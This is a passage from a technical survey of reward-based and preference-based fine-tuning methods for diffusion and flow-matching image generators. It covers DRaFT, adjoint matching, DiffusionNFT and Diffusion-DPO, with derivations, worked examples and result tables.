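The last denoising steps caused another problem because they add very little noise. Their Gaussians are so narrow that a tiny difference between two models' means changes the probability enormously. If the means differ by 0.01, the average log-ratio is 0.005 when the standard deviation is 0.1, but 50 when it is 0.001. A few such terms multiplied into the correction factor above outweigh all the others. Zhang and colleagues therefore cut off the end of each saved path and regenerated it with the current model. Training became unstable without this truncation and diverged without the correction factor.

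OP-GRPO reached Flow-GRPO's final performance in 34.2% of the training steps, averaged over its tasks. After 1,020 steps on GenEval, it scored 0.88, compared with 0.68 for Flow-GRPO. Their best scores were nearly the same, 0.96 and 0.95, so the benefit is mostly speed. On a video model, OP-GRPO matched Flow-GRPO in 30.1% of the training time and ended with clearly better results. Reusing a larger share of samples sped up training further but made it less stable. Training speed improved by 23.1% with a 5% share, while a 25% share made training faster still but risked divergence.

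### Training with noise, generating without it

Flow-GRPO trains a random sampler, but users normally run the deterministic one. For the pretrained model the choice hardly matters, because the random sampler's extra noise and compensating drift cancel. This depends on the network's predictions matching the density of samples at every noise level. Fine-tuning rewards only the random sampler's final images and does nothing to preserve this match, so switching to the deterministic sampler afterwards can change the results. DiffusionNFT does not use step probabilities, so it can train with either sampler.

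Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, studied the resulting difference in average reward, which they call the reward gap. In simple, exactly solvable Gaussian examples, the gap shrinks towards zero as the denoising process gets longer. For general networks, they proved that the gap grows at most with the square of the noise level. This bound contains constants that depend on the network, so it doesn't give a numerical limit for a real image generator.

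They also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO on PickScore, using 1.2 times the standard noise level, until the reward collapsed. The gaps below are the random sampler's score minus the deterministic sampler's.

| Reward | Before training | Step 800 | Step 1,400 | Step 1,476 (collapse) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageReward | 0.160 | 0.057 | 0.020 | 0.564 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.162 | 0.072 | -0.010 | 0.685 |
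| PickScore (trained) | 0.115 | 0.178 | 0.090 | 0.907 |

Sheng and colleagues conclude that the gap consistently narrows during training. That holds well for ImageReward and the aesthetic score, but the gap on the training reward went up and down and finished only slightly below where it started. The gap also existed before training, when the theory predicts none, so the sampler's finite steps or errors in the network presumably account for part of it. In a separate comparison at the same noise level, the deterministic sampler's PickScore still rose from 20.69 to 21.17 after 200 training steps.

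Which sampler scores higher can also vary. On FLUX.1 trained with MixGRPO, which mixes random and deterministic steps, the deterministic sampler scored higher on ImageReward. For image generators, the mismatch between samplers seems tolerable until training collapses, when it becomes large.

The random sampler's error matters more for models compressed to run in about four steps, because the sampler is accurate only for small steps. If the earlier example instead jumps from $t = 0.5$ to $s = 0.25$, the total noise weight is 0.37 when it should be 0.25. An existing method, Flow-CPS, keeps the total correct by requiring $a^2 + b^2 = s^2$, where $a$ is the weight of the fresh noise and $b$ is the weight of the predicted noise. This constraint doesn't determine the split between the two, which Flow-CPS sets by trial and error.

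Wu and colleagues derived a rule for the split. For any given change in the predicted velocity, they choose the split that changes the step's probability distribution least, as measured by KL divergence. The same choice also minimises the variance of the log-ratio between the new and old models, which makes it less likely that a given change runs into the clip. The answer is

$$b = \frac{s^2(1-t)}{t(1-s)}, \qquad a = \sqrt{s^2 - b^2}$$

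For the jump from 0.5 to 0.25, this gives $b \approx 0.08$ and $a \approx 0.24$, so nearly all the noise is fresh. Wu and colleagues tested the method on four-step versions of the image model Qwen-Image and the video model Wan2.1, using the deterministic sampler for generation. It reached higher final rewards than Flow-GRPO and Flow-CPS.

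## Can a reward train the model without treating denoising as a series of decisions?

Policy gradients use only the value of the reward, so they have to estimate from many random variations which changes to an image raise its score. Many rewards are neural networks, though, and backpropagation through such a network computes how each pixel affects the score. Reward backpropagation uses this gradient to update the denoiser directly. DiffusionNFT does not need this gradient. It uses the ordinary denoising loss, changed so that the model moves towards its good images and away from its bad ones.

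### Sending the gradient back through the sampler

A sampler is a chain of differentiable operations, so the chain rule connects the final score to the weights. If $J_t$ is the matrix of derivatives of $x_{t-1}$ with respect to $x_t$, the gradient is

$$\frac{dr}{d\theta} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla r(x_0)^\top J_1 J_2 \cdots J_{t-1}\,\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial \theta}$$

In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) called this method DRaFT and applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 sampling steps. Memory is an obstacle because backpropagation normally stores the output of every layer, and the network runs 50 times. Clark and colleagues trained only low-rank adapters and stored only the noisy sample at the start of each step, recomputing the layers' outputs during the backward pass. This let them backpropagate through all 50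 steps but required extra computation.

The full gradient worked less well than a truncated one. The formula multiplies up to 49 matrices, and if each stretched the gradient by 10%, the product would stretch it about 100-fold. Clark and colleagues found that gradients exploded as they were propagated further back, and that clipping them only partly helped. DRaFT-K therefore keeps only the terms for the last $K$ steps. With an aesthetic reward, results worsened as $K$ rose above 10, and $K = 1$ gave the most reward for the computation used.

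Training on the last step does more than retouch the image, because the same weights run at every step and so the update changes the early steps too. When Clark and colleagues switched the trained adapter on for only part of the sampling process, they found that it mattered in both the early and late steps.

ReFL, an earlier method from the ImageReward team, truncates the chain differently. It stops the sampler at a random step near the end, predicts the clean image in a single step, and backpropagates the reward of that prediction through that step. The stopping point must be late because a single-step prediction from an early, noisy sample is blurry. DRaFT-LV, the most efficient variant that Clark and colleagues tested, adds a little noise to the finished image several times, denoises each copy and sums the gradients. Using two copies made training about twice as efficient as DRaFT-1, with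 about 10% more computation.

DRaFT-LV maximised the aesthetic score more than 200 times as fast as DDPO, even against corrected DDPO results supplied by Black and colleagues. After a larger run on a mix of preference rewards, the model almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the original model did so less than half the time. With longer training on the aesthetic reward, however, the images became nearly identical to one another. Multiplying the adapter's correction by a number below 1 after training, which moves the model part of the way back to its starting point, reduced this problem better than a KL penalty or early stopping.

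### Rewards without a gradient

A reward that counts objects changes only in whole steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and backpropagation can't use it to train the model. Developers can sometimes substitute a smooth reward. Clark and colleagues rewrote JPEG compression in differentiable operations and rewarded images that changed little when compressed. They also removed people from pictures of a farmers' market by penalising an object detector's confidence scores and the areas of its bounding boxes.

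Lamba and colleagues describe a more general option, training a second network to imitate the reward and using that network's gradient. The second network is only reliable on outputs like those it was trained on, and fine-tuning moves the diffusion model's outputs away from those. A reward that comes from a program, a simulator or a person's click therefore usually calls for a method that needs only the score.

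### Adjoint matching

DRaFT and ReFL increase the reward and rely on truncation or early stopping to keep the model near its starting point. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) instead aims for the exact optimum $\pi^*$ of the reward-minus-KL objective, and treats fine-tuning as a control problem. The pretrained model moves the sample from noise to image, fine-tuning adds a steering term, and the objective is the final reward minus a penalty on steering. When the sampler is stochastic, this penalty equals the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and pretrained models' denoising paths from the same starting noise.

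That shared starting noise causes a bias. Suppose half of all starting noises lead to picture A 90% of the time and picture B 10% of the time, and the other half do the reverse. A has a reward of 0 and B has a reward of 2. Overall the pictures are equally likely, so at $\beta = 1$ the optimum $\pi^*$ gives B a probability of $e^2/(1+e^2)$, or 88%. But the penalty applies to each starting noise separately, so fine-tuning raises B's probability from 10% to 45% in one half and from 90% to 99% in the other, which averages only 72%. With a deterministic sampler, each noise leads to exactly one picture, so the ideal solution to the control problem is to change nothing.

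Domingo-Enrich and colleagues remove the bias by adding so much noise during training that the finished image no longer depends on the starting noise. For a flow matching model, this "memoryless" schedule is

$$\sigma_t^2 = \frac{2t}{1-t}$$

At $t = 0.5$ the memoryless schedule gives $\sigma_t \approx 1.41$, twice the noise in the Flow-GRPO example above. The original sampler of Ho and colleagues already follows this schedule, so the change mainly affects flow matching models and deterministic samplers. After training, the model can use any sampler, including a deterministic one. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues proved that, within their family of samplers, only the memoryless schedule lets the model switch samplers after training and still produce $\pi^*$.

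Training first generates an image with the memoryless sampler. It then computes the reward gradient at the finished image and carries it back along the path, multiplying by the reference sampler's derivatives at each step, to obtain a vector $g_t$ for every noisy sample. Finally it fits the velocity at each step to a fixed target:

$$v_\theta(x_t, t) \;\rightarrow\; v_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t) - \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\, g_t$$

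Here the reward includes the factor $1/\beta$. Because the targets are fixed, the weight update doesn't require backpropagation through the whole chain. The true gradient also includes terms for how the steering term varies with $x_t$. Adjoint matching omits these terms, which average to zero at the optimum and take a lot of computation. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) therefore describes the vector as a surrogate that generally differs from the true gradient but preserves the optimum, so the theory guarantees the solution but is less informative about how training reaches it.

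Domingo-Enrich and colleagues trained a flow matching image generator on ImageReward for roughly the same time with each method. The scores below come from deterministic sampling. HPSv2 is a model of human preferences that was not used in training.

| Method | Prompt match (ClipScore) | Preference (HPSv2) | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 28.32 | 17.89 | 56.53 |
| ReFL | 30.06 | 23.06 | 32.69 |
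| DRaFT, last step | 30.95 | 24.37 | 27.39 |
| DRaFT, all 40 steps | 30.07 | 24.06 | 36.53 |
| Adjoint matching, low reward weight | 31.41 | 23.29 | 43.10 |
| Adjoint matching, high reward weight | 31.65 | 24.49 | 37.24 |

Adjoint matching's lead over DRaFT-1 in HPSv2 is smaller than the standard errors, so its clearer advantages are in prompt match and diversity. It still lost about a third of the original diversity at the high reward weight. Developers can directly adjust the balance between reward and diversity by changing the reward weight, whereas with DRaFT they have to choose when to stop training.

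### DiffusionNFT, step by step

*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains the model on the forward noising process and uses neither the reward gradient nor the probabilities of denoising steps.

As in Flow-GRPO, each round begins by generating and scoring a group of 24 images for each prompt. The method then converts each raw score into a number between 0 and 1, which it treats as the probability that the image is "good":

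$$r = \frac12 + \frac12\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{raw}} - \text{group mean}}{Z},\, -1,\, 1\right)$$

$Z$ sets the scale and can be the standard deviation of rewards across all prompts. With $Z = 0.4$, raw scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 become probabilities of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Four nearly equal scores, from 0.50 to 0.53, would become probabilities between 0.48 and 0.52, so a shared $Z$ avoids amplifying tiny differences as GRPO does.

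Now imagine dividing a very large number of images at random into a good pile and a bad pile, according to these probabilities. A model trained on the good pile would have velocity $v^+$, and one trained on the bad pile $v^-$. Since the best velocity prediction is an average over possible images, the current model's velocity must be a weighted average of the two:

$$v_{\text{old}} = q\,v^+ + (1-q)\,v^-$$

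where $q$ is the average of $r$ over the images that could have produced the noisy sample $x_t$. So the step from $v^-$ to $v_{\text{old}}$ points in the same direction as the step from $v_{\text{old}}$ to $v^+$, and bad images provide information about where to go.

Training two extra networks would be cumbersome. DiffusionNFT trains one network, $v_\theta$, and defines the positive and negative models implicitly, as mixtures of it and the frozen $v_{\text{old}}$:

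$$v_\theta^+ = (1-\kappa)\,v_{\text{old}} + \kappa\,v_\theta, \qquad v_\theta^- = (1+\kappa)\,v_{\text{old}} - \kappa\,v_\theta$$

As $v_\theta$ moves in one direction, the negative model moves equally far in the other. The loss asks the positive model to fit the good images and the negative model to fit the bad ones:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r\,\lVert v_\theta^+ - v \rVert^2 + (1-r)\,\lVert v_\theta^- - v \rVert^2 \Big]$$

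Here $v = \epsilon - x_0$ is the usual flow matching target. For a single image and noise sample, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$v_\theta = v_{\text{old}} + \frac{2r-1}{\kappa}\,(v - v_{\text{old}})$$

Training moves the prediction towards an image with $r = 1$ and equally strongly away from one with $r = 0$, while an average image has no effect. Suppose a noisy sample could come equally well from a good image with a velocity of $+1$ or a bad one with a velocity of $-1$, so that $v_{\text{old}} = 0$. At $\kappa = 1$, training on both images moves the optimum to $+1$, the velocity of the good image. At $\kappa = 0.5$, the optimum overshoots to $+2$. The optimum exactly reproduces the good pile when $\kappa = 2q$. In practice, $\kappa$ is a constant, and Zheng and colleagues used 1 for stability or 0.1 for speed.

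### Negative samples and free choice of sampler

Without the negative term, the method becomes a form of reward-weighted regression. Every weight is then zero or positive, so training can still move the model towards poor images, only less strongly than towards good ones. When Zheng and colleagues removed the negative term, rewards collapsed almost at once. They note that for language models, by contrast, training only on good answers is a strong baseline.

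The loss uses a finished image and its score but not the steps that produced the image, so any sampler can generate it and training doesn't need to store the denoising path. Deterministic samplers gave better results than random ones, especially on PickScore, which is sensitive to leftover noise. Training on the ordinary noising process also helps preserve the match between random and deterministic samplers, a match that Flow-GRPO can lose.

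DiffusionNFT can become unstable in other ways. When Zheng and colleagues generated each batch with the newest weights, training progressed rapidly and then collapsed. So they generate images with a moving average of past weights, which they update more slowly as training proceeds. Training also collapsed when the loss counted the least noisy samples most heavily.

### How much faster than Flow-GRPO?

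DiffusionNFT raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 steps to reach 0.95. However, Flow-GRPO used classifier-free guidance throughout, which raises the pretrained model's score from 0.24 to 0.63 before any training. Much of DiffusionNFT's apparent gain therefore recovers what guidance already provides. Achieving this without guidance is still useful, because guidance needs two predictions at each denoising step.

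Zheng and colleagues also trained Flow-GRPO from the model without guidance, which makes for a fairer comparison.

| Training reward | Flow-GRPO | DiffusionNFT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GenEval | 0.97 after 4,000 steps | 0.98 after 1,000 |
| Accuracy of drawn text | 0.96 after 1,000 | 0.97 after 150 |
| PickScore | 23.62 after 4,000 | 24.03 after 2,000 |

The final scores are close, so the benefit is mainly speed. Zheng and colleagues report a 3- to 25-fold speedup when training is measured in hours rather than steps. Training on one reward had drawbacks for both methods. After training on GenEval alone, DiffusionNFT's PickScore was 21.92, below the 22.34 of the untrained model with guidance.

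Training on five rewards in stages avoided this. After 1,700 steps, a single model without guidance scored 0.94 on GenEval, 0.91 on drawn text and 23.80 on PickScore. Three scores not used in training also rose above those of the original model with guidance. ImageReward, for example, rose from 0.85 to 1.49. These scores also come from learned models, and may share the training rewards' weaknesses.

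### Models that generate in a few steps

The argument for DiffusionNFT depends on the network predicting an average velocity over the possible clean images. Generators compressed to run in about four steps often predict something else. A MeanFlow model, for example, predicts the mean velocity over a stretch of the path, so it can cross that stretch in one step.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MeanFlowNFT*, applied the unmodified DiffusionNFT loss to three such generators. Training was unstable in all of them, and one diverged within 400 steps. Their method first converts the jump velocity $u$ into the velocity at a single time. For a jump from $t$ to $s$, the two are related by

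$$v = u + (t-s)\,\frac{du}{dt}$$

MeanFlowNFT applies the DiffusionNFT loss to $v$ but still generates images with $u$. The trained and frozen models have to use the same estimate of the derivative. When Huang and colleagues estimated it separately for each model, the difference between the two estimates overwhelmed the reward signal, and training collapsed.

With four sampling steps, MeanFlowNFT reached an ImageReward score of 1.45 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, against 1.41 for a 40-step DiffusionNFT model. The 40-step model was much better at drawing text (0.91 against 0.65), which MeanFlowNFT's training rewards did not measure. On the video generator Wan2.1, the four-step MeanFlowNFT model scored 84.33 on VBench, a test of video quality, against 82.57 for a 50-step model trained with reinforcement learning. But the four-step model scored 83.71 before MeanFlowNFT training, so most of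 that lead came from the earlier compression.

### What the methods share

These methods look unrelated, but Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, show that most of them fit the denoiser to the same kind of target. Let $V_t(x_t)$ be the value of a half-finished sample, roughly the reward to expect if denoising continues from there. The ideal model satisfies

$$\nabla \log p^*_t(x_t) = \nabla \log p^{\text{ref}}_t(x_t) + \frac{1}{\beta}\nabla V_t(x_t)$$

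In other words, it follows the reference model plus a push towards higher value. Nobody can compute $\nabla V_t$ exactly for an image generator, so the methods differ mainly in how they estimate it. DRaFT, ReFL and adjoint matching use the reward's gradient. DDPO and Flow-GRPO multiply the reward by the random noise added at a step, and this too estimates a gradient, by Stein's identity:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big] = \sigma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla r(x+\sigma\epsilon)\big]$$

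If the reward is $3x$, for instance, the left side averages to $3\sigma$, and dividing by $\sigma$ gives the slope of 3 without differentiating the reward. Zheng and colleagues reached the same conclusion about Flow-GRPO, describing it as an estimate of reward backpropagation.

Reward gradients taken from one-jump predictions vary little but are badly biased at early denoising steps. Reward-times-noise estimates are unbiased but vary most at the late steps, where little noise remains. Lee and colleagues argue that many published weighting schemes simply give less weight to the steps where the method's own estimate is poor.

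Two gradient-based methods, VGG-Flow and Residual ∇-DB, train an extra network to correct the bias of the one-jump prediction, but Lee and colleagues found its contribution negligible. They replaced the one-jump gradient with the gradient at the finished image and gave the early steps more weight instead of less. Rewards then rose faster on both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium. This simpler gradient is still an approximation because the method doesn't backpropagate through the denoising chain.

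For gradient-free training, Lee and colleagues generated more continuations from the steps that mattered most for the reward. On GenEval, which depends on layout, those were the early steps. This version scored 0.97 with an estimated fifth of TempFlow-GRPO's training compute, although they took TempFlow-GRPO's results from a published graph instead of rerunning it. DiffusionNFT is closely related but does not fit the framework exactly.

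*Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It starts from adjoint matching's condition for the optimum and eliminates the reward gradient using the identity behind policy gradients. The resulting loss uses the reward to correct the ordinary flow matching target, and needs neither a random sampler nor a backward pass along the path. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the method reached Flow-GRPO's highest reward in up to 50 times fewer training steps, with slightly less computation per step.

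### The reward-based families compared

For rewards without a gradient, current evidence favours training on the forward process over step-by-step policy gradients, at least for speed on image generators. For rewards with a gradient, DRaFT is simpler, but adjoint matching keeps more variety in the outputs. All of these methods are still vulnerable to reward hacking.

| Family | Reward gradient needed? | Samplers allowed in training | What training must store | Known weakness |
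| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward-weighted regression | No | Any | Finished images and scores | Never pushes away from bad images |
| Policy gradients (DDPO, Flow-GRPO) | No | Random ones with known step probabilities | The denoising path and its step probabilities | Noisy estimates; every step gets the same credit |
| Reward backpropagation (ReFL, DRaFT) | Yes | Any differentiable one | Layer outputs for the steps it differentiates, or inputs to recompute them | Exploding gradients over long chains; loses diversity quickly |
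| Adjoint matching | Yes | Random, with the memoryless schedule | The denoising path and a target for each step | Extra backward pass along every path |
| Forward-process training (DiffusionNFT) | No | Any | Finished images and scores | Collapses if updates are too fast; unreliable on few-step models without changes |

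## How can a model learn from pairwise choices without a reward model?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs only stored preference pairs, whereas every method so far needs a score for each image the model generates. Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO for language models in 2023, and Wallace and colleagues adapted it to diffusion models later that year as Diffusion-DPO. Liu and colleagues name Stable Diffusion 3 among the models that build on Diffusion-DPO. Training generates no images and uses no reward model, so a training step is much like one in ordinary fine-tuning.

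### Solving for the reward

The optimum of the reward-minus-KL objective multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divides by the total $Z$. DPO turns this formula round. Taking logarithms gives the reward in terms of the two models:

$$r(c,x) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(c) + \log\pi^*(x\mid c) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\big]$$

In the earlier example with three pictures, alignment at $\beta = 1$ multiplied the probability of picture C by 3.73 and that of picture A by 0.504. The logarithms of these factors are 1.32 and $-0.68$. They differ by 2, the gap between the two rewards. We can therefore recover the difference in reward from the models' probabilities before and after alignment.

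Any model $\pi_\theta$ has an implicit reward in this sense, which Lai and colleagues define as the reward for which that model would already be the optimum. DPO puts the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and fits it to people's choices. $Z$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between the preferred image $x^w$ (the winner) and the rejected image $x^l$ (the loser):

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^w\mid c)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\right)$$

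This is the loss for a reward model, with the generator in place of the reward model. The KL penalty has no separate term, but $\beta$ still controls it. The model predicts that 88% of people prefer the winner when the two scores differ by 2. That takes a difference of 2 between the log-ratios at $\beta = 1$ and a difference of 20 at $\beta = 0.1$, so a smaller $\beta$ moves the model much further from the reference.

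The derivation is exact if the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters' choices and the network can represent the optimum. But the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so a model can lower it by making the winner more likely, or by making both images less likely as long as the loser's likelihood falls by a larger factor.

### From whole paths to one noise level

A diffusion model can't cheaply compute $\pi_\theta(x)$, so Diffusion-DPO starts from whole denoising paths, whose probabilities are products of Gaussians. It gives each path a reward, defines an image's reward as the average over the paths that lead to it, and penalises the KL divergence between path distributions. The same algebra as before then gives

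$$L = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{paths}}\!\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{0:T})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{0:T})} - \log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{0:T})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{0:T})}\right]\right)$$

The inner average is over the paths by which the current model could have produced each stored image. Sampling these paths is intractable because the sampler starts from noise, and there is no way to make it end at a chosen image. Diffusion-DPO instead adds random noise to the stored image, as in ordinary training. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) lists this substitution as a separate step in its derivation of the loss, which makes it clearer that the substitution is an approximation.

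The log-ratio of a path is a sum over its $T$ steps, or $T$ times the average over steps. Computing every step for every pair would take far too long, so Diffusion-DPO moves the average outside the logistic loss. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, Jensen's inequality ensures that the average of the losses is at least as large as the loss of the average, so training minimises an upper bound. The bound can be loose. If a path had two steps, with arguments to $\sigma$ of 4 and $-4$, the loss of the average would be $-\log\sigma(0) = 0.69$, while the average of the losses would be 2.02.

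What remains at each step is a ratio of Gaussian probabilities, which reduces to denoising errors. Write $e_\theta = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2$ for the error of the trained model on a noisy image and $e_{\text{ref}}$ for the error of the reference model. The final loss is

$$L_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\Big(-B\big[(e^w_\theta - e^w_{\text{ref}}) - (e^l_\theta - e^l_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

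where the scale factor $B$ combines $\beta$, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. A training step picks a pair and a random noise level, adds noise to both images, and runs both networks on each of them. For a flow matching model, errors in the predicted velocity take the place of errors in the predicted noise.

| Step in the derivation | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Penalise the divergence between paths instead of images | Changes the objective to a stricter one |
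| Replace the model's own paths with random noising | Approximation, with no guarantee on its error |
| Move the average outside the logistic loss | Upper bound |
| Use one random noise level per pair | Unbiased estimate of that bound |
| Turn Gaussian probabilities into denoising errors | Exact, up to a weight for each noise level |
| Give every noise level the same weight | Simplification |

After the second step, the final loss is an upper bound on the substituted loss and need not bound the original one.

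Lai and colleagues simplify further in their textbook by dropping the logistic function and minimising the weighted difference in errors directly. This keeps the direction of each update, but the updates no longer shrink once the model ranks a pair correctly, and the loss has no lower limit. The research papers keep the logistic function.

*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) compares Diffusion-DPO with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \Vert \pi^*)$, whereas Diffusion-DPO approximately minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \Vert \pi_\theta)$, over denoising paths. Both divergences are zero when the model matches the optimum, $\pi^*$. Otherwise, Diffusion-DPO most heavily penalises missing outputs that the optimum would produce, while reinforcement learning most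 heavily penalises producing outputs that the optimum would avoid. The paper's method, DMPO, minimises the divergence in the same direction as reinforcement learning.

### When both errors rise

Suppose the scale factor is 100, and the reference model has an error of 0.12 on the preferred image and 0.14 on the rejected one.

| | Error on preferred image | Error on rejected image | Argument of $\sigma$ | Loss |
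| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 3 | 0.049 |
| Model 2 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 5 | 0.007 |

Model 1 has become better at denoising the preferred image. Model 2 has become worse at denoising both images, yet its loss is seven times lower because its error on the rejected image has grown so much. The size of the update is also proportional to $1-\sigma$ of the argument, which is 0.047 for model 1 and 0.007 for model 2, so once a model is in model 2's state, training on this pair does very little to correct it.

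*Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained with Diffusion-DPO. The gap between the two errors widened as intended, but both errors rose. Scores from two human-preference models increased early in training, then levelled off or fell, and the images developed oversaturated colours and damaged textures. The same network denoises both images, and both are for the same prompt, so a change in the weights that raises the error on the rejected image often raises it on the preferred one too.

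Their repair limits the rejected image's influence on each update. Let $g^w$ and $g^l$ be the gradients of the two errors, $\eta$ the step size, and $\lambda$ the weight on the rejected image. To first order, an update changes the preferred image's error by

$$-\eta\big(\lVert g^w\rVert^2 - \lambda\, g^w\!\cdot g^l\big)$$

The preferred image's error does not rise as long as $\lambda \le \lVert g^w\rVert^2/(g^w\!\cdot g^l)$. If the gradients point in opposing directions, no positive $\lambda$ raises it. For example, if $g^w = (1, 0)$ and $g^l = (2, 1)$, the limit is $\lambda = 0.5$. At this limit, the preferred image's error stays level while the rejected image's error still grows. At $\lambda = 1$, the preferred image's error rises by $\eta$.

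Computing this limit from the gradients of all the weights raised the time per training step from 183 to 314 seconds. Fu and colleagues therefore used gradients with respect to the network's output, which added about one second, and multiplied the limit by a tuned constant to compensate (0.1 for Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5). The mathematical guarantee applies only to the slower version with very small steps, but the faster version still kept the preferred image's error low throughout training.

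Other methods address the same imbalance. DPOP, a method from language models, filters out updates that would harm the preferred output. MaPO gives the preferred image a fixed extra weight and drops the reference model, and DSPO gradually increases the preferred image's weight during training. *PrefPI* (2026), which trains a diffusion policy on generated trajectories, caps how much the rejected sample's error can contribute and penalises any increase beyond the cap. If the increase in the rejected sample's error were capped at 0.02, model 2 in the example would have an argument of 1 and a loss of 0.31 before the penalty. Model 1's loss would stay at 0.049, so training would favour model 1, the better model.

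Fu and colleagues compared several of these methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Method | HPSv2 | ImageReward | CLIP (prompt match) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 0.270 | -0.05 | 0.348 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.284 | 0.66 | 0.359 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.274 | 0.17 | 0.355 |
| Diffusion-DPO with the safeguard | 0.283 | 0.62 | 0.360 |
| DPOP | 0.278 | 0.37 | 0.356 |
| MaPO | 0.276 | 0.33 | 0.353 |
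| DSPO | 0.284 | 0.65 | 0.360 |
| DMPO | 0.277 | 0.32 | 0.355 |
| DMPO with the safeguard | 0.285 | 0.71 | 0.361 |

The safeguard improves Diffusion-DPO considerably, but supervised fine-tuning, which uses no rejected images, scores much higher than the plain version and slightly higher than the safeguarded one on both preference models. The order changes on SDXL, a larger and newer generator, where supervised fine-tuning lowered ImageReward from 0.90 to 0.85, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 1.02 without the safeguard and 1.03 with it.

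The training data probably explain the difference. The pairs come from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of people's choices between generated images, and many of those images came from generators stronger than Stable Diffusion 1.5. Copying them improves a weak model but worsens a strong one. Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone therefore can't show how much a method learned from the comparisons rather than from copying the images.

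### Does the label hold for a half-finished image?

Raters compare finished images, but the loss applies their choice at every noise level. This is the same credit problem as in Flow-GRPO. If a rater rejects a well-composed portrait because of a six-fingered hand, the loss also trains the model away from the composition, the only part of the image still visible at high noise levels. The noisy versions also come from adding noise to a stored image, so the model might never pass through them when it generates one.

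D3PO, another early adaptation of DPO, avoids the artificial paths. It treats denoising as a series of decisions, as DDPO does, and applies the DPO loss to the probabilities of individual steps on the preferred and rejected paths. But it assumes that every step towards the preferred image was the better one, which *SEE-DPO* (2024) describes as a possibly strong assumption.

Step-by-step preference optimization (SPO) uses a new preference at each step. It draws several candidates for the next step from one noisy image, and a separate model that can evaluate noisy images picks the best and the worst. Because both candidates come from the same image, the comparison concerns only that step. The drawback is that SPO brings back a reward model. Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, add that this model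 mostly rewards fine detail such as texture and lighting, so it does little to improve how well the image matches the prompt. SPO also needs random steps to produce different candidates, which makes it hard to use with deterministic flow matching models.

#### Recovering the path by inversion

With a deterministic sampler, only one path leads to each image, and running the sampler backwards should recover it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Inversion-DPO*, use this to replace random noising. At each step, the method takes the current image $x_{t-1}$, predicts its noise $\hat\epsilon$ and the clean image $\hat x_0$, and recombines them at the next noise level:

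$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon$$

The recovered path would be exact if the network predicted the same noise at $x_t$ as at $x_{t-1}$. The two predictions are close when the steps are small, so using more steps makes the path more accurate. The loss compares the trained model's predictions directly with the reference model's along this path. It uses one squared difference for each image instead of two errors, and it avoids the randomness of the added noise.

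Li and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on 851,293 pairs from Pick-a-Pic. With 20 inversion steps, their model reached a PickScore of 0.2247 after 1,000 training steps, about the same as Diffusion-DPO after 2,000 (0.2245). With 80 inversion steps, they report a more than fourfold speedup. These comparisons are in training steps and exclude the network evaluations for inverting each image. Their rerun of Diffusion-DPO on two GPUs also ended below the 0.227 they list for it in their main results.

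Final scores improved as the number of inversion steps rose from 20 to 80 (PickScore went from 0.228 to 0.232), which supports the idea that a more accurate path helps. In a user study, people preferred Inversion-DPO to Diffusion-DPO 73% of the time and to the original SDXL 67% of the time. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, however, its scores were nearly the same as Diffusion-DPO's.

#### Contrasting two denoisers at every step

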